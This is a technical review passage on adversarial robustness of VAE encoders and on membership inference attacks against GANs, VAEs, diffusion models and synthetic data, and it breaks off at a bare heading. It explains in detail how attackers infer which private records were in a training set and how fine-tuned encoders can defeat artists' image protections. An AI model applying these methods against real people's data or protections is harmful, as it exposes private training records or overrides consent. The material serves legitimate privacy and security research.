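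Barrett and colleagues used $r = 8$ and $c = 0.5$ in their experiments. With $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$ and both constants at 5, the guarantee covers input changes up to 0.22. With both at 10, it covers only 0.05. On an MNIST digit, 0.22 is less than 1 per cent of the pixel range per pixel, while the attacks of Kos and colleagues had an average distortion of about 3. The guarantee also allows an output change of 8, which is about 29 per cent of the range per pixel and enough to damage a digit badly.

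Within those limits, the guarantee holds for every picture and against any attacker, including one who knows the whole model. Measured margins were larger than the certified ones, and larger on average than an ordinary VAE's. Reconstruction quality again suffered. Constants below about 5 harmed it too much, and constants above about 10 left the model no more robust than an ordinary VAE. All the experiments used small fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

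More noise can raise the margin that Camuto and colleagues guarantee, but it lowers the margin in Barrett and colleagues' formula. In Barrett and colleagues' experiments, noise mattered far less than the Lipschitz constants, but they also used much less of it. When they checked their certificate, $\|\sigma\|$ was at most 0.25 over the whole code, while Camuto and colleagues added noise of up to 1 to each number in the code.

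### Correcting the code after encoding

Kuzina and colleagues correct a trained VAE's codes without changing the VAE itself. They reason that an attack moves the code to a place where it no longer fits the picture well. For example, a faint change to a picture of a 4 can make the encoder return the code of a 7, even though the picture still looks like a 4. The decoder can reveal the mismatch because it would draw a 7 from that code.

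The defence uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method for drawing random samples from a distribution. It starts at the encoder's code for the altered picture $x^*$ and looks for codes with a low value of

$$U(z) = -\log p(x^*|z) - \log p(z)$$

which is low when the decoder assigns high probability to the picture and the code is plausible under the prior. In each step, the program gives the code a random push, follows the gradient of $U$ for a while (20 small moves for the simple VAEs), and then accepts or rejects the new position. After several hundred steps, it passes the code on to the decoder or to a classifier.

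The table shows results without and with HMC, for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. Color MNIST is MNIST with coloured digits, and its accuracy figures are for recognising the digit.

| Dataset | Similarity of reconstructions under attack | Classifier accuracy, no attack | Classifier accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% |
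| Color MNIST | 0.36 → 0.96 | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% |

According to the paper's abstract, HMC does not reduce performance on unaltered inputs. This is true for reconstruction, where the squared error on MNIST fell from 579 to 478, but the classifiers became much less accurate. This is probably because they were trained on the encoder's own codes, and HMC moves the codes elsewhere.

HMC is also slow. On MNIST, 500 steps raised the time per picture from 0.0001 to 0.05 seconds. On CelebA, with a large hierarchical VAE, 1,000 steps raised it from 0.4 seconds to about a minute.

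The main tests used an attacker who didn't know about HMC. In an experiment on digits, Kuzina and colleagues also let the attacker optimise through the HMC steps. Small changes then failed, and large ones redrew the digit, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9. This is encouraging but not conclusive. HMC takes a different random path every time, which makes the attacker's gradients unreliable, but averaging over many runs might get around that. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the more sophisticated attacks developed against classifiers' defences.

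### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

Adversarial training, a standard defence for classifiers, attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Lee, Kim and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion's VAE in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) and named the result SRL-VAE. They changed only the encoder, so the existing decoder and denoiser still work with it.

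For each training picture, the program runs ten steps of PGD to find a change of at most 8/255 per pixel that makes the reconstruction as bad as possible. It then updates the encoder to minimise

$$\text{error}\big(\text{dec}(\text{enc}(x^*)),\, x\big) + \alpha\Big(\|\mu - \mu_0\|^2 + \|\log\sigma^2 - \log\sigma_0^2\|^2\Big)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction of the original picture $x$ from the attacked one, $x^*$. The second, the originality loss, keeps the code of $x$ close to the one the original encoder gave it ($\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$). Fine-tuning on 100,000 pictures took about seven hours on four graphics cards.

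Lee and colleagues say that SRL-VAE improves quality as well as robustness. On ImageNet, the FID of reconstructions fell from 3.71 to 3.09, although LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16. They compared SRL-VAE only with the original encoder, not with one that had the same extra training on unaltered pictures, so the improvement in FID could have come from the extra training alone rather than the attacks. The trade-off also reappears in their tests. A smaller $\alpha$ made the encoder more robust, but removing the originality loss altogether raised the FID on COCO, another image collection, from 7.9 to 15.5.

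They call this the first adversarial training method designed for VAEs, but Smooth Encoders, one of the methods Kuzina and colleagues compared, had already trained an encoder on PGD attacks. The strongest version kept 87 per cent accuracy on Color MNIST digits when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.2. Its reported reconstruction error was more than five times that of an ordinary VAE, though Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the original papers.

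Lee and colleagues report no attack optimised against the new encoder. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) ran that harder test on world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. An encoder turns the camera picture into a latent code, and a predictor works out what happens next. The attacker uses the latent attack to make the picture's code resemble that of a different scene.

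Researchers fine-tuned the encoders of four world models to map an attacked image to the code the original encoder gave the clean image, then ran new white-box attacks on each fine-tuned encoder. One of the four models, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, uses the VAE of the video generator Wan2.2 as its encoder. With the perturbation limited to 4/255, the attack raised the error in the robot's estimated state from 0.73 to 1.34 with the original encoder, and from 0.78 to 0.94 with the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning therefore removed about three quarters of the error added by the attack, but made the model slightly less accurate on clean images. In two of the smaller models, whose encoders are not VAEs, it removed almost all of the attack's effect.

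Rathbun and colleagues also prove that training the predictor can't make up for a fragile encoder. If two different scenes receive the same code, the predictor has to treat them alike, however well trained it is. In their experiments, training the predictor on attacked pictures gave little or no protection and made planning worse on clean ones. A VAE's decoder has the same limitation when the code is its only input.

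Robust encoders may not transfer well between uses. Rathbun and colleagues had to fine-tune on images from each robot's own task, because a general dataset such as ImageNet was not enough.

### Robust encoders and artists' protections

PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze protect pictures by misleading the networks that encode them, so an encoder that is harder to mislead weakens that protection. Lee and colleagues used these tools as the attacks in their test, editing 100 protected pictures and comparing the results with edits of the unprotected originals. SRL-VAE cut the FID from 221 to 68 for PhotoGuard, from 146 to 61 for Mist and from 86 to 57 for Glaze, so the edits were much closer to those of the originals.

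An encoder can't distinguish a fraudster's changes to an image from the changes an artist makes to protect it. A developer who hardens an image editor against malicious pictures will therefore also disable artists' protections, perhaps without meaning to. Someone who wants to defeat these protections can fine-tune a published encoder at modest cost.

Adversarial training may not be necessary. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* describes a simpler method that retrains the encoder to give a picture with random noise the same code as the clean picture. If a protection fails against the retrained encoder, it depended on quirks of the original one. This may also explain some of SRL-VAE's success against the protections, since Lee and colleagues did not recompute them for the new encoder.

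Protections are adapting too. *VOID* (2026) presents a protection that amplifies the variance of the latent code, and tests it against an opponent who fine-tunes the encoder, decoder and denoiser together. The opponent uses the protected picture as the reconstruction target, since it looks almost the same as the original. The fine-tuning needed about 79 GB of graphics memory, made no progress for more than 70 steps, and still produced badly blurred edits. Adding a KL penalty to reduce the variance sped up the fine-tuning but didn't fix the edits. The test doesn't cover an encoder like SRL-VAE's, which learns its robustness in advance from 100,000 other pictures.

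## Membership inference from a discriminator's scores

An attacker who can run a GAN's discriminator may be able to use its scores alone to work out which records were in the training set. This can expose private information without altering a picture or a latent code.

Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* that the discriminator is essentially a binary classifier, and that every "real" example it receives during training comes from the training set. Like any classifier, it can overfit, and it then scores those records higher than real records it was not trained on. *GAN-Leaks* adds that the discriminator's task is very close to membership inference, because it is trained to separate the training set from generated samples, which are non-members.

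The best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. In practice, $p_{\text{data}}$ is a list of $n$ training records with probability $1/n$ each. A generator that spreads its output smoothly has practically no chance of producing any of them exactly, so the formula gives 1 at every training record and 0 at everything else the generator might produce. A discriminator with unlimited capacity, trained to convergence against a fixed generator, would therefore be a perfect membership test. Real discriminators are less accurate because their capacity is limited and the generator keeps changing during training.

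### Score, sort, take the top

The white-box attack in LOGAN requires no training. The attacker has a set of candidate records and knows, at least roughly, the number $n$ that were in the training set. The attacker runs every candidate through the discriminator, sorts them by score and labels the top $n$ as members. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ can set a minimum score instead.

Hayes and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the attacker's $n$ picks that were members. Because there are also $n$ members to find, this equals the share of the training set that the attacker recovers. The expected accuracy of random guessing is the members' share of the candidate pool, so whether 40 per cent is a good result depends on that share.

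In the black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target's discriminator, so they train a substitute. They do this by training a new GAN with the target's samples as its "real" data. The new discriminator learns to give high scores to anything that looks like the target's output. If the target has overfitted, its output clusters around its training records, so those records should score higher than unseen ones. The attacker then sorts the candidates as before. The target can be any generator, including a VAE, because the attack uses only its samples.

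Hayes and colleagues trained their target models on random 10% subsets of two datasets, LFW (13,233 photographs of faces) and CIFAR-10. DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and DCGAN+VAE is a VAE-GAN hybrid. BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder, and its training loss depends on how well it reconstructs real and generated images.

| Target | White-box, LFW | White-box, CIFAR-10 | Black-box, LFW | Black-box, CIFAR-10 |
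|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 100% | 100% | 40% | 37% |
| DCGAN+VAE | 100% | 80% | 38% | 20% |
| BEGAN | 62% | 19% | not tested | not tested |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A score of 100 per cent on LFW means that all 1,323 training faces ranked above all 11,910 unseen ones. BEGAN's 19 per cent on CIFAR-10 is only nine points better than guessing, though Hayes and colleagues thought its samples were good. So a GAN can work well without its discriminator revealing much about which images were in the training set.

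The black-box attack is much weaker but quick and cheap. Its 50,000 training steps, with 32 samples each, took about 42 minutes on one graphics card. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Hayes and colleagues assumed, the 1.6 million samples would cost about $2,400.

Accuracy rose to 60 per cent on LFW and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10 when the attacker already knew 30 per cent of the members and 30 per cent of the non-members. When the attacker knew 20 per cent of the members and no non-members, accuracy rose to nearly 60 per cent on LFW but didn't improve on CIFAR-10.

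### Two tests that were too easy

Hayes and colleagues also attacked a DCGAN trained on retina photographs, and their results there are the most likely to concern a hospital. White-box accuracy was 95 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Black-box accuracy was only 22 per cent, but side information raised it to 81 per cent.

However, the training set consisted of the photographs graded 2 or higher on a 0-to-4 scale of diabetic eye disease. Those make up 19.7 per cent of the collection, so the guessing rate of 20 per cent implies that the non-members were the photographs graded 0 or 1. A discriminator trained only on diseased eyes could score them above healthier ones without memorising any photographs. The attacker with side information had labelled examples of members and non-members, which is enough to train an ordinary disease detector. The experiment therefore can't distinguish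 memorisation from disease detection.

Another LFW test has a milder version of this problem. Its training set was every photograph of the ten most photographed people, so an attack could identify the training images just by recognising those people. The white-box attack reached 98 per cent on DCGAN and the black-box attack 63 per cent. The random tenths in the table don't have this flaw, so they are better evidence.

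### Small training sets and hundreds of passes

The LFW models were trained on 1,323 faces, and the attack on DCGAN became perfect after 250 epochs (passes through the training set). On CIFAR-10, with 6,000 training images, the hybrid model leaked little for the first 250 epochs. The attack's accuracy stayed between 10 and 20 per cent during that period, then climbed to 80 per cent by epoch 400.

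GANs often need hundreds of epochs before their samples look good, so this result shouldn't be dismissed as careless overtraining. Hayes and colleagues note that the original DCGAN work used about twice as many updates as they did, after adjusting for the size of the training set. The small training sets are less typical than the long training, but *GAN-Leaks* reports the greatest danger below 10,000 records, and many medical collections are that small.

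Hayes and colleagues also trained models on larger shares of each dataset. The black-box attack's improvement over guessing shrank as the share grew, and almost vanished at 90 per cent. This is little reassurance, because guessing is already right 90 per cent of the time in that case, so even a perfect attack could gain only ten percentage points. The white-box attack's accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent at every size.

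Training for a long time on a small dataset doesn't guarantee a leak, either. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025) repeated the white-box attack on MuseGAN, which composes music for five instruments. When the model was trained on half the data, the attack averaged 50.4 per cent, compared with 49.7 per cent for guessing. They then trained on a tenth of the data for ten times as many rounds, expecting the model to overfit. The attack averaged 11 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Chow and colleagues call this result even worse, but both are about equally close to chance.

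The researchers suggest that the model may not have overfitted much, or that pieces of music may be too similar for the attack to work. They ran the experiment partly because developers still use adversarial losses to train audio codecs such as SoundStream and EnCodec, which are components of newer music generators. Those codecs also have discriminators, and the attack's failure against MuseGAN's discriminator doesn't show that theirs are safe.

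### What 40 per cent accuracy is worth

On LFW, the black-box attack correctly identified about 529 of the 1,323 training faces, or 40 per cent, where guessing would have found 132. It also wrongly flagged 794 faces, or 6.7 per cent of the 11,910 that weren't in the training set.

The attack's results would be less reliable in a more realistic set of candidates, where members are rarer. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, and the two error rates stayed the same, about 6 per cent of the flagged candidates would be members. Sebag and colleagues' attack on discriminators trained on MNIST without privacy protection also produced many false positives, flagging 39 per cent of non-members along with 88 per cent of members.

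Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made this complaint about the whole field in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They tested the simplest attack, which treats a low loss as a sign of membership, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time on the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, which it ranked as the most likely members. The attack was good at recognising non-members but could not identify members with confidence.

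Raw scores are a flawed sign of membership because some records are easy for any model. A discriminator may give a plain, well-lit face a high score whether or not the face was in its training data, and may give an unusual face a lower score even after memorising it. LOGAN sorts records by raw score, so it would rank the plain face as more likely to be a training record.

### Comparing each record with itself

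Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, asks how a model's loss on one particular record changes when that record is in the training set. To find out, the attacker trains many "shadow" models of the same kind as the target, each on a random part of a similar dataset. Some have trained on the record and some haven't. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the record's losses in the first group and another to its losses in the second, then computes the record's loss $\ell$ on the target model and takes the ratio

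$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. A large ratio means the loss fits models trained with the record much better than models trained without it. The attacker accuses only records above a threshold, chosen to keep false accusations rare. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no test based on the same measurement can catch more members at the same false-positive rate, provided the two distributions are right. The Gaussians are only approximations, so LiRA isn't quite optimal.

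Here are two invented faces, using $-\log D(x)$ as the discriminator's loss.

| | Plain face | Unusual face |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, trained with the face | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average loss, trained without it | 0.22 | 1.80 |
| Standard deviation in both groups | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Loss on the target model | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.02 | about 790 |

LOGAN would rank the plain face above the unusual one because its loss is lower. LiRA gives almost no evidence about whether the plain face was in the training set, but very strong evidence that the unusual one was.

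On classifiers, LiRA identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is still widely regarded as the best black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates. The paper also found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, which the model's owner can compute without training shadow models. If this also holds for discriminators, an owner could look for signs of risk by comparing a discriminator's loss on training and unseen records, though an average can miss a few people whose records are highly exposed.

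### LiRA on GANs and diffusion models

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) applies LiRA to the discriminator's loss. The experiment used 256 models of each of three GAN designs (BigGAN, MHGAN and StyleGAN). Every model was trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack identified fewer than 30 per cent of members, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, an attack with a 30 per cent rate would correctly identify 7,500 members and wrongly flag about 25 non-members. That would be a far more serious leak than LOGAN's black-box attack, which correctly identified 529 members and wrongly flagged 794 non-members.

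Diffusion models leaked more than GANs. They have no discriminator, so Nasr and colleagues used the denoiser's error in predicting the added noise. This error doesn't distinguish members from non-members when there is so little noise that the prediction is easy for any image, or so much that it is nearly impossible. The attack worked best between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000, and they settled on step 100. A basic version identified 7 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Averaging the loss over repeated noise draws and mirrored copies of the image raised this to 44 per cent. In the direct comparison with GANs, they report 50 per cent.

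Part of the difference may come from training length. Nasr and colleagues compared the models at their default settings, and diffusion models usually train for a long time. After a diffusion model processed 5 million images, roughly 200 passes through its training set, the attack identified 5 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. After 102 million images, or about 4,100 passes, it identified 99 per cent. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the GANs' advantage comes from their design.

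At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, LiRA identified fewer than 20 per cent of members in the best classifiers and over 70 per cent in the diffusion models. This supports the view that generative models can leak more than classifiers, though the same reservation about training length applies.

The attacks also need different parts of the model. Anyone who receives a diffusion model can compute the loss, because the model can't generate without its denoiser. A GAN can generate without its discriminator, so its developer can release it without the part this attack needs.

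### Keeping the discriminator private

The simplest precaution is to delete the discriminator after training, or at least not to publish it. *GAN-Leaks* calls releasing it an "exceptionally high risk", and notes that this normally happens only when developers publish a whole GAN so that others can fine-tune it. Hayes and colleagues considered other ways an attacker could get the discriminator, such as a data breach or a complete model copied onto phones.

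Hiding a discriminator's parameters doesn't prevent membership inference if its scores are still returned. Sebag and colleagues describe their attack as black-box because it needs no parameters, but it does need the discriminator's raw output. A company that sells generated pictures has no reason to provide that output, but one that uses a discriminator to detect anomalies may return it with every query.

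An attacker who gets only generated samples can still train a substitute discriminator, as LOGAN did. But the substitute learns about the training set only from those samples, so it can't recover what only the original discriminator had memorised. That probably explains much of the fall in attack accuracy from 100 to 40 per cent on LFW. A stronger attack could exceed 40 per cent, because LOGAN sorted raw scores and predates LiRA.

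Withholding the discriminator also does little to protect the training data if the published generator reveals which samples it was trained on. In *GAN-Leaks*, an attack that used the generator's parameters to reconstruct each candidate did better against a VAE-GAN than LOGAN did with access to the discriminator.

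## Membership inference from generated samples

An attacker without the discriminator has to compute a score for each record from the generator's output, because the generator doesn't return one. Most of these attacks assume that an overfitted generator produces samples unusually close to its training records. How well they work depends on whether the attacker has only samples, can choose the latent codes, or has access to the generator's parameters.

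### Counting samples near a record

The simplest approach needs only samples. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, scored a record $x$ by the share of generated samples $g_1, \dots, g_n$ that land within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d(g_i, x) \le \varepsilon\big]$$

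Each sample adds 1 to the sum if it is close enough and 0 otherwise. With a million samples, an attack took about seven minutes and cost roughly ten cents in rented computing time.

To measure distance on MNIST, the attacker first reduced each image to 40 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which images vary most. The attacker then set $\varepsilon$ to the median distance between a candidate and its nearest generated sample. Half the candidates therefore have at least one sample within range, and the attacker labels those as members. With this choice of $\varepsilon$, a candidate's label depends only on whether its nearest sample is within range, regardless of how many other samples are.

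They also built an attack for someone who has a whole VAE. It encodes the record, decodes many random draws of the code and averages the error:

$$f_{\text{rec}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\text{dec}(z_i) - x\|, \qquad z_i \sim q(z|x)$$

Training pushes this same error down for every training record, so members tend to score higher.

Hilprecht and colleagues tested attacks on single records by mixing 100 members with 100 non-members. They also tested attacks on whole sets, where the attacker gets two sets of 100 records and has to say which one came from the training data. The set test represents a regulator who suspects that a company trained on a particular collection without permission. Random guessing is right half the time in both tests. The table gives the accuracy on sets for models trained on a tenth of each dataset.

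| Training set | GAN, counting | VAE, counting | VAE, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75% | 99.75% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 90% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65% | 72.5% | 100% |

Membership was much harder to infer for single records. The counting attack was right 60 per cent of the time against the MNIST VAE and 52 per cent against the CIFAR-10 VAE. The reconstruction attack was right 70 per cent of the time on MNIST and 98.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 VAE's samples were too blurry to show recognisable objects. A VAE that produces poor samples can therefore still leak membership to an attacker who has its encoder and decoder.

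More training data weakened both attacks, though the reconstruction attack still worked well on sets of records. When the VAE trained on 40 per cent of MNIST instead of 10 per cent, the counting attack fell to 57.5 per cent on sets, while the reconstruction attack fell only from 100 to 98.5 per cent. On single records, the reconstruction attack fell from 70 to 57 per cent.

### Why averaging over every sample fails

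Hilprecht and colleagues also tried a kernel density estimate, averaging Gaussian bumps as in the example with five ages, but with one bump on each generated sample. It did no better than guessing. They concluded that only very close samples give much evidence of membership. Their tests of the radius support this. When they widened it to include the closest 1 per cent of all distances between candidates and samples, accuracy on MNIST sets fell to about 60 per cent for the VAE and about 50 per cent for the GAN.

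A plain average of distances can hide the effect of overfitting, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose overfitting moves 20 of a million generated samples from a distance of 10 to a distance of 1 from a training record. The record's average distance to the samples falls by only 0.00018. That drop would be lost in the variation between records, since an ordinary picture is closer to most samples than an odd one whether or not it was in the training set. But the number of samples within a distance of 1 might rise from 5 to 25.

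A kernel gives distant samples less weight, so a narrow enough kernel should avoid this. *GAN-Leaks* starts from the same kernel formula but keeps only the nearest sample, and reports that adding the others made almost no difference. The earlier failure may therefore have come from the kernel's width or the distance measure rather than from density estimation itself.

### Rebuilding the record

*GAN-Leaks* asks how closely the generator can copy a record. An attacker with samples only takes the nearest of 20,000. An attacker who can choose latent codes searches for the code whose output is closest to the record, by trial and error if the parameters are hidden and with gradients if they aren't. In the full version for images, the search minimises

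$$L(x, G(z)) = \lambda_1 \|x - G(z)\|^2 + \lambda_2\, \text{LPIPS}(x, G(z)) + \lambda_3 \big(\|z\|^2 - \dim z\big)^2$$

where LPIPS measures visible difference and the last term keeps the code about as long as a random one. A small remaining error counts as a sign of membership.

Like a discriminator's raw score, though, this error depends partly on how easy the picture is, whether or not the model trained on it. The attacker therefore trains a reference generator $G_r$ on similar but separate data and subtracts its error:

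$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L\big(x, \text{best copy from } G\big) - L\big(x, \text{best copy from } G_r\big)$$

Suppose the attacker has to choose between these two records.

| | Simple non-member | Complex member |
|---|---|---|
| Error under the target model | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Error under the reference model | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.15 |

An attacker who uses the raw error wrongly picks the simple record. They would pick the complex one if they used the difference between the two models' errors, because the target reproduces that record much better than a model that never trained on it.

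This calibration raised the white-box AUC from 0.59 to 0.68 for a Progressive GAN and from 0.63 to 0.76 for a VAE-GAN. When the attacker had only generated samples, it added at most 0.01 on the same faces. Chen and colleagues say that it helps in every case, but their tables show no change for DCGAN in the white-box setting and a drop from 0.99 to 0.96 for a medical GAN trained on 64 patients.

The next table gives calibrated AUCs for models trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs.

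| Attacker's access | Progressive GAN | DCGAN | VAE-GAN | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Choice of latent code | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Generator's parameters | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Publishing the generator is riskier than publishing its samples. DCGAN's resistance to membership inference is less reassuring than it looks, because Chen and colleagues attribute it to poor image quality.

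When the attacker had only generated samples, the size of the training set affected the attack's success most. Before calibration, the attack on the Progressive GAN had an AUC of 0.99 with 512 training photographs, 0.79 with 2,048 and 0.51 with 20,000. On intensive-care records, the calibrated attack on one GAN fell from an AUC of 0.89 with 1,024 patients to 0.56 with 8,192. Against MedGAN, another design, the AUC was only 0.55 even with 1,024 patients, so the number of records isn't the only factor.

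### Testing several records together

People often contribute more than one record, such as a series of scans. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Performing Co-Membership Attacks Against Deep Generative Models*, assume that the attacker has $n$ records and knows that either all or none of them were in the training set. They train a small network $A$ to turn each record into a latent code, minimising

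$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta\big(x_i,\, G(A(x_i))\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the record and its copy. Because one network serves the whole group, what it learns from one record can help it rebuild the others. If the final error is low, the attacker labels the whole group as members. Liu and colleagues tested the attack with white-box access to the generator or decoder.

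| Training set | Records per test | GAN | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | 64 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CelebA, 500 people | 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| | 16 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, 100 patients | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| | 8 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The figures for large groups are rough. Liu and colleagues divided 512 member digits and 512 non-member digits into groups, which gives only eight groups of each kind when the group size is 64. The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one member group and one non-member group, that the attack ranks correctly. Eight groups of each kind make 64 pairs, so AUCs of 0.92 and 0.94 differ by about one pair.

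Still, large gains from grouping are to be expected, since averaging reduces the noise in the scores. If single records give an AUC of 0.60 and their scores are independent and Gaussian, averaging the scores of 16 records gives 0.84, and averaging 64 gives 0.98. An attack that is weak on one photograph can therefore become strong when applied to a person's whole album. The same attack can help a photographer show that a company trained on the album, provided there is a fair set of non-members for comparison.

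### Comparing synthetic data with reference data

Calibration doesn't require a second generator. DOMIAS, from van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, estimates how densely the synthetic data and a set of real reference data each cover the area around a record, and divides one by the other:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{synthetic}}(x)}{\hat{p}_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

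A high ratio means that the generator produces more records like $x$ than expected from the population. The attacker needs the synthetic file and reference data from the same population, but no access to the generator.

In the example with five ages, the wide bumps gave the member aged 90 a density of 0.0059 and the non-member aged 80 a density of 0.0062, so choosing the person with the higher density gave the wrong answer. Suppose the reference data give densities of 0.002 at 90 and 0.006 at 80. Dividing each original density by its reference density gives about 3.0 for the member and 1.0 for the non-member, so the member now has the higher score.

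*GAN-Leaks* does something close to this. Its kernel makes density proportional to $e^{-L}$, so subtracting two errors amounts to taking the logarithm of a density ratio.

Van Breugel and colleagues attacked synthetic housing data from TVAE, a VAE for tabular data. DOMIAS beat LOGAN, Hilprecht's counting attack and *GAN-Leaks* at every training-set size and training length they plotted. However, DOMIAS can require a lot of reference data. One of their experiments used 10,000 reference records for a training set of 500.

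Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, describe two later attacks that make the comparison differently. The Data Plagiarism Index divides the number of synthetic records among a record's nearest neighbours by the number of reference records among them. Gen-LRA adds the record to the reference data and checks whether the synthetic data then look more probable.

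### Simulating the generator with and without the record

The most sensitive attacks on synthetic tables imitate the whole process of making them. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, adapted shadow models to this setting. The attacker draws many training sets from reference data, puts the target record into half of them, trains a generator on each and produces a synthetic table from each generator. A classifier then learns to estimate

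$$\Pr\big(x \in T \mid h(S)\big)$$

where $T$ is the training set, $S$ is the synthetic table and $h(S)$ is a summary of it, such as its averages, correlations and histograms. Finally, the attacker applies the classifier to the table that the owner released. LiRA also compares models trained with and without a record, but it needs the target model's loss, while this attack needs only the released table, the training algorithm and reference data.

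Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data either fails to prevent inference attacks or loses its usefulness. This matters to a data owner who hopes to rely on a good generator instead of formal privacy protection, since a synthetic table can resist the attack simply because it preserves little of the original data.

The attack takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to repeat the whole procedure for every target record. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) trained each generator 1,200 times to run one such attack. They cite an earlier evaluation that needed 75,000 records to study training sets of 1,000.

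### GANs compared with VAEs

Hilprecht and colleagues found that VAEs leaked more membership information than GANs on all three of their datasets, and Liu and colleagues reached the same general conclusion. Both mostly blame overfitting. But on Liu's chest X-rays the GAN leaked more, with an AUC of 0.85 on single scans compared with 0.68 for the VAE. Only the GAN had residual blocks, so the comparison also reflects a difference in network design.

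The attacker's access probably matters more than whether the generator is a GAN or a VAE. In *GAN-Leaks*, an attacker with the model's parameters achieved an AUC of 0.94 against the VAE and 0.68 against the Progressive GAN, but an attacker with only samples achieved 0.54 against both. On a table of census records, Scassola and colleagues' measure was 0.533 for CTGAN and 0.542 for TVAE, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

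The case that VAEs are more vulnerable to membership inference than GANs is therefore strongest when the owner publishes the decoder, which learns directly from the training records. When the owner releases only samples, the evidence is mixed, and Hilprecht's counting results are the main reason to think VAEs are more vulnerable.

### Distance to the closest record

Companies that sell or share synthetic tables often rely on distance to the closest record (DCR), a check that takes much less computation. It compares each synthetic row's distance to the nearest training record with its distance to the nearest record in a hold-out set of real data that the generator never saw. The table fails if clearly more than half of the synthetic rows are closer to the training data.

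Scassola and colleagues compared DCR with several attacks on 11 generators and three datasets. They counted a risk as detected if the score was above 0.5 in every repetition. DCR detected a risk in 3 of the 33 cases, and DOMIAS did so in 22. Shadow models aimed at an unusual record detected a risk in 19 of the 21 cases where running them was feasible.

The table shows some of the scores on the census data, with 1,000 training records. A dash means that nobody ran the attack.

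| Generator | DCR | DOMIAS | ReMIA | Shadow models, typical record | Shadow models, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.125 | 0.510 | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.592 |
| TVAE | 0.130 | 0.510 | 0.542 | – | – |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.503 | – | – |
| SynthPop (statistical) | 0.566 | 0.595 | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.790 |
| BayNet (Bayesian network) | 0.764 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.828 |

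The distance to closest record (DCR) scores for CTGAN and TVAE are far below 0.5, the score expected for a realistic table that doesn't leak. This is probably because the synthetic rows were unrealistic, so training records were usually closer to real hold-out records than to synthetic ones. A generator can therefore pass the check because its output is poor, even if it leaks. DCR also pools easy and difficult records without the calibration that made *GAN-Leaks* work better, and a score for the whole table can hide a leak that affects a few people.

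### ReMIA

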